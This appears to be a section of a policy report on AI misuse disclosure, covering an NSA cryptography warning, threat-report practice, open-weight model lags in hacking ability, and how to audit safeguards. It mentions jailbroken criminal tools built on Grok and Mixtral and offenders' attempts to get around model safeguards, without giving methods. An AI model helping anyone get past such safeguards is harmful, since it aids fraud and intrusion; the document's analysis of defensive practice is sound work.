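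The NSA issued the public warning on 2 December, urging everyone who runs or supplies national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. In a joint statement, the NSA and two other US bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. His confirmation matters because the result is unpublished and outsiders cannot check it.

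The agencies did not identify the affected methods, and this vagueness caused confusion. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, connected the warning to Anthropic's lattice papers, which had come out two days earlier. If those papers had prompted the warning, the advice to move to the new standards would have seemed odd, because the papers had cast some doubt on those standards. The companies did not make clear until 5 December that the two discoveries were unrelated.

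A useful warning also has to reveal something about the weakness, because people can't replace a weak method without knowing which methods to move to, and that advice narrows down where the weakness lies. The day after the warning, Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a common method of the older kind, and an attacker could reasonably treat that announcement as a clue.

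Delaying the warning would also have carried risks. The NSA said adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, so anything sent with weak encryption may be exposed even if its owner upgrades next year (WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*). The warning changed some companies' plans. OpenAI and Anthropic now aim to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, brought its deadline forward from 2029 to 2027.

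### The request for a pause

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. HeadTopics describes a narrower request, to limit the work to small, defined teams in close contact with the agency. VandeHei says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. The companies' joint statement announced no pause, and Khaleej Times, in *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), took this to mean that they were still running tests.

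The statement cites Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography. Her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, because defenders need time to respond. But she thinks slowing the research would be a mistake. People trust a cryptographic method because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so fewer attempts would leave everyone less sure which methods are safe. She also argues that no one can confine mathematics to one country or a few laboratories, and that a pause by legitimate researchers would not stop an adversary from making the same discovery. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

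Her argument is strongest against a long pause. If a rival is a year away from the same discovery, defenders are better off knowing about it now and using the year to upgrade. Her argument is weaker against another worry VandeHei reports among intelligence officials, that China might steal the work from the companies. The research could then give an adversary an attack it would otherwise have taken much longer to find.

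The narrower request would address some of that risk without ending the research, and is compatible with much of what Goldwasser says, but it would still exclude most academic cryptographers. The independent reviewers Mowshowitz quotes want the companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Keeping successful attacks secret is no reason to withhold reports of failed ones, which would reassure people about the replacement methods and give an attacker relatively little help.

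### What goes into a public threat report

Developers face similar choices when they publish accounts of misuse, which the perpetrators can also read. Suppose the developer in the invented dental clinic case now wants to warn the public about the man who extorted the clinics.

A developer could publicly name a person who misused its model. That might help other victims recognise him, and naming a state-backed group can help governments justify sanctions. But the developer knows the person mainly through a payment card and some network addresses, which may belong to someone else, and a false accusation could ruin an innocent person. Anthropic often uses its own labels, such as GTG-20006, to describe a group without accusing anyone. Labels cause confusion when each company invents its own. For example, the group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard is also known as APT29 and Cozy Bear. Anthropic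 helped readers by linking GTG-20006 to public reporting on that group and stating how sure it was.

Leaving out a name doesn't always conceal it, as the press coverage of the unnamed Yemeni rocket builders showed.

Publishing indicators lets any clinic search its own records for the man's addresses, including clinics the developer would not have thought to contact. But he can read the list too, and may switch to new addresses the same day. The developer can reduce this problem by giving the indicators to competitors and likely victims first, then publishing them once they have had time to search. Publishing no indicators also has drawbacks. Some security specialists complained that they could neither use nor check Anthropic's 2025 report on the Chinese state group GTG-1002 because it contained no technical indicators.

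How quickly a developer should give a warning depends on who needs it. Some of the cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report may have been about nine months old. That is soon enough for researchers studying how criminals use AI, but far too late for a company whose passwords have been stolen. A developer can publish reports on a regular schedule if it contacts victims as soon as it finds them. It may also have good reasons to wait, such as a police investigation or a jailbreak it has not yet fixed.

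Leaving out hazardous details makes a report harder to check, as with Anthropic's biology cases. Readers have some reason to be suspicious, because a dramatic case makes the company's model look powerful and its investigators look skilled. Anthropic dealt with this problem in its lattice research by having outside cryptographers examine the work and publish their own assessment. It could similarly show the full records of the biology cases to a few independent biologists in confidence and let them say publicly whether they agree.

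## Judging whether safeguards and sharing reduce harm

Independent biologists could confirm that Anthropic judged its cases correctly and still not know whether closing the accounts prevented any harm. The researchers who held them might have switched to another model and finished the same work a week later. Judging whether safeguards work requires comparing what offenders did with what they would have done without the safeguards, and few published figures allow that comparison.

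### What would count as success

The best result would be fewer victims or smaller losses. Safeguards can also help by making crime harder, for example if an extortionist has to spend a week replacing his accounts instead of attacking another hospital. Sharing helps if a second company finds him sooner than it would have on its own.

Companies mostly publish counts of bans and reports, which are poor evidence of whether safeguards and sharing reduce harm. Suppose a developer bans 300 accounts one year and 600 the next, and each offender has one account. Misuse may have doubled, with the developer catching 30% of 1,000 offenders and then 30% of 2,000. Or there may have been 1,000 offenders in both years, while the developer's detection rate rose from 30% to 60%. If offenders instead open new accounts after being banned, the 600 accounts may belong to only 300 people.

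A count also gives a small operation the same weight as a large one. In one 2026 case, Anthropic removed an account that a French advertising agency had used to run about 70 fake news sites. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of the articles drew hardly any readers. In another, Anthropic removed an account in the Central African Republic whose Russian-speaking user wrote pro-Russian material for a radio station that broadcast it daily. Anthropic rates such operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how far content spreads. It put the French network in the second category and the radio operation in the fourth.

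The scale is more informative than a ban count, but it measures only how far the material spread. It does not measure whether the material changed anyone's mind, how much Claude contributed, or what happened after the ban. Sometimes the harm continues, as with the surveillance system in Mali, which kept running on local computers.

Offenders' costs may be easier to measure than harm. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) suggests tracking the prices of services that get around safeguards. In 2023 one seller charged $1 for a fake nude picture, or $40 for 50. That price should rise if image models become harder to misuse, but it also depends on demand, computing costs and what other companies allow. In early 2026 xAI's Grok produced sexualised images of real people with very few restrictions, which could have pushed the price down even if every other developer's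 safeguards had improved.

### How far behind open-weight models are

One objection to bans is that offenders will move to open-weight models, which the developer cannot monitor. If those models are just as good, a ban delays offenders only briefly, and the developer can no longer see what they are doing. A ban hinders them more when the open-weight models are much worse, because they lose a capability they need.

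In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 performed about as well at hacking as the best closed models from 6 to 10 months earlier. By mid-2026 the lag had fallen to between 4 and 7 months.

The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks that test individual hacking skills. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated company networks in which a model must carry out a long attack by itself. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025.

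AISI gives the long attacks less weight because it has fewer of them, though they resemble real intrusions more closely. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so real attacks on well-protected companies would be harder for either kind of model.

The open-weight models' own safeguards barely slowed the testers, and the models were cheap to run. A long run cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was weaker on the long attacks.

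AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses outside data to put the gap in general ability between open and closed models at 4 to 8 months. Chris Meserole, director of the Frontier Model Forum, gave Congress a similar figure. According to Just Security, he said that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, but that the lead had shrunk to 4 to 6 months, partly because of distillation. His figure does not independently confirm AISI's, because he was comparing countries, not open and closed models.

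These lags may not hold for newer models. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI could not predict whether open-weight models would catch up as quickly as before. If the lag stayed at four to seven months, open-weight equivalents would have arrived between August and November.

### What a lag is worth

The numbers in this example are invented. A new closed model can find a serious flaw that exists in 10,000 systems. Defenders get the model immediately and start repairs. The developer's safeguards prevent attackers from using it, so attackers must wait for an open-weight model that can find the same flaw. Slow defenders repair 10% of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, and fast defenders repair 40%.

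| Lag before attackers catch up | Systems repaired by slow defenders | Systems repaired by fast defenders |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 6,513 | 9,940 |
| 7 months | 5,217 | 9,720 |
| 4 months | 3,439 | 8,704 |

In this example, repair speed matters more than the length of the lag. Fast defenders repair 8,704 systems in four months, which is more than slow defenders repair in ten. The slow defenders would need more than 19 months to repair that many.

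Real defenders cannot start repairs on the first day. If they need two months to find the flaw, confirm it and write a fix, a four-month lag leaves only two months for repairs. The fast defenders then repair 6,400 systems and the slow ones 1,900. Because preparation takes just as long when the lag is shorter, all the lost time comes out of repairs.

A delay only postpones an attack unless defenders use the time to prepare. A water company whose control system no longer gets updates will be as vulnerable in seven months as it is today. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) expects attackers to take more interest in small water, energy, healthcare and local government operators as AI makes attacks cheaper. These organisations often have weak defences and probably fix vulnerabilities slowly, so they are likely to benefit least from a delay.

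Delaying misuse does more good when the harm is continuing, as with romance fraud. If safeguards keep a scammer from expanding for six months, the additional people he would have cheated in that time keep their money, even if he cheats others later and nobody has improved their defences.

AISI tested only hacking and warns against applying its results to other abilities. In biology, the equivalent of a software update might be a new vaccine or wider screening of DNA orders, either of which could take years, so a lag of a few months would probably give much less protection in biology than in hacking.

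### Which models offenders actually use

Offenders may keep using mainstream AI products even after a good open-weight model exists. Hughes and colleagues collected nearly 98,000 cybercrime forum discussions from between November 2022 and December 2025, and read about 3,200 of them closely. They later added a smaller sample that ran to July 2026. Forum members who used AI mostly chose mainstream products, and from January 2026 many took up Claude for ordinary programming. Some tried downloaded models to avoid restrictions, but found them slower and less useful.

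Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) similarly reports that criminals were interested in running their own models but still got more done with commercial ones. One seller of hacking tools called a local model "more of a burden than something productive". Forum members put the cost of a good private system at between $5,000 and $50,000. But some of the models they discussed dated from 2023, and GLM-5.2 came out months after these conversations, so an offender who tried again now would probably be less disappointed.

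People who sell AI services to criminals use both commercial and open-weight models. The security companies Rapid7 and ReliaQuest both found that criminals usually adapt such models instead of building their own. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes one tool that ran on Grok and another based on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. xAI could cut off the first tool's access to Grok, but Mistral could not recall copies of Mixtral that people had already downloaded.

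Other evidence suggests the move has already begun. Flashpoint, which sells threat intelligence, says attackers now produce malicious code and phishing messages mostly on private systems that defenders cannot see. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that the barriers to criminals' use of AI were starting to fall, partly because open-weight models were catching up. Chinese models were also common in attackers' copies of ARTEX, which is consistent with the move but does not show how many attackers ran the models on their own machines. Some may have rented them, and someone who rents a DeepSeek model from a hosting company leaves records with that company.

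All these sources miss some offenders. Forums attract those who want advice or customers, and Anthropic's investigators see only Claude users. A skilled offender who uses a private model might appear in neither place. Check Point first thought a team had built VoidLink, an advanced piece of malware. It learned only from the developer's careless mistakes that one person had built the first working version in under a week with a commercial AI coding tool.

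The displacement objection is convincing for well-funded attackers and for sexual abuse images, which open models can already produce. It was too strong as a claim about ordinary cybercriminals, at least until mid-2026. After late 2024, forum members complained that ways around mainstream models' safeguards had become hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Hughes and colleagues regard this as good evidence that safeguards make large-scale misuse harder for beginners. But as open-weight models improve, beginners have less reason to keep trying to get around those safeguards.

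### How far to trust the companies' reports

Much of the public evidence on misuse comes from the companies that sell the models, and they choose which cases to publish. Even Guru and colleagues, who studied 832 banned accounts, do not report how many accounts Anthropic banned in total, so readers cannot calculate from their study what share of bans involved serious attacks.

The offenders that companies catch may also be unusual. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that the Chinese state group GTG-1002 had used Claude, where Anthropic was likely to notice, instead of a private model. She suspected that the group wanted publicity, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Her explanation is speculation, but groups that do not mind being discovered will be easier to find than those that do.

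Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, was among those who criticised Anthropic's 2025 report on GTG-1002 for its lack of indicators. He added that it described standard techniques that defenders could already detect. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but pointed out that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had stepped in.

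The Stack reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence. LeCun was not a neutral critic, since Meta had released open-weight models.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had sharing agreements with it. This sharing helps those organisations defend themselves, but it does not let anyone else check the claims. Klein also told CyberScoop that people had built the framework behind the attacks, which was the hardest part, and that without AI the campaign would have needed a team of about ten. Anthropic published indicators for several groups in September 2026, which partly answers Beaumont's complaint.

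AI developers have a commercial incentive to disclose misuse of their models. Jones (2025), in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing*, argues that these disclosures make Anthropic look responsible, and that hackers' choice of Claude makes its technology look superior. Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem* defends such reports against people who dismiss them as marketing, noting that security companies rarely disclose attacks on themselves.

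A report can be good marketing and still be accurate, so outside confirmation is a better guide to its accuracy than the company's motives. In the Central African Republic case, All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, provided the initial tip, and its reporting independently confirmed who was involved. By contrast, the estimate of AI's share of GTG-1002's work depends entirely on Anthropic's reading of its own records.

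### Looking for an effect on offending

The forum study by Hughes and colleagues comes closest among this evidence to measuring how safeguards affect offenders. It records what offenders say about safeguards but has no comparison group that faced weaker ones. The study also mentions earlier research that found more abusive network addresses and more reports of cryptocurrency scams after ChatGPT's release. That research concerns the arrival of AI, not the effect of safeguards, and many other things changed at the same time.

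Figures from older sharing schemes, such as Lantern's account totals and the audits of the US government's indicator service, also don't measure how many crimes the sharing prevented.

Developers could run better tests. For example, a company could apply a new safeguard against minor fraud to a random half of its accounts, then compare how often users from each half appeared in victims' complaints or other companies' warnings. Offenders with accounts in both halves would make the safeguard's effect harder to measure. It would be wrong to test safeguards against weapons development or child abuse this way, because half of the accounts would have weaker protection against misuse.

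### What auditors would need to see

Companies would first have to count misuse in the same units. One company might record a resale network with thousands of fraudulent accounts as a single operation, and another as thousands of bans. Auditors would also need denominators, such as how many accounts were active and how many of them the company flagged, reviewed and banned.

Missed offenders are harder to count. If one conversation in 100,000 is malicious, an auditor would have to read 100,000 random conversations, on average, to find one. Comparing two companies' lists would take much less reading. Suppose that, among people who use both companies' models, one company finds 200 offenders and the other finds 150, with 30 on both lists. The first company has found 30 of the second's 150, or 20%. If it has also found 20% of all offenders, there are about 1,000. Together, the two companies have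 found 320 and missed about 680.

This method, which biologists use to estimate animal populations, assumes that the companies find people independently of each other. If both mostly catch the same careless offenders, the true total is higher than 1,000. The auditor would also need confidential access to both lists and a reliable way to match people across them.

Auditors should ask what share of banned people return, how soon, and what they do before the company notices. A low recorded return rate may mean that few banned people come back, or that the company fails to recognise those who do, as OpenAI failed to recognise the Tumbler Ridge shooter.

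To judge whether sharing works, auditors need to know when the first company detected the misuse, when it sent a warning, when the second company read the warning and when that company acted. If detection takes one day, legal review takes ten and the recipient's investigation takes two, better classifiers will not make the response much faster. Auditors should also record how often the recipient had closed the account before the warning arrived, because those warnings probably changed little.
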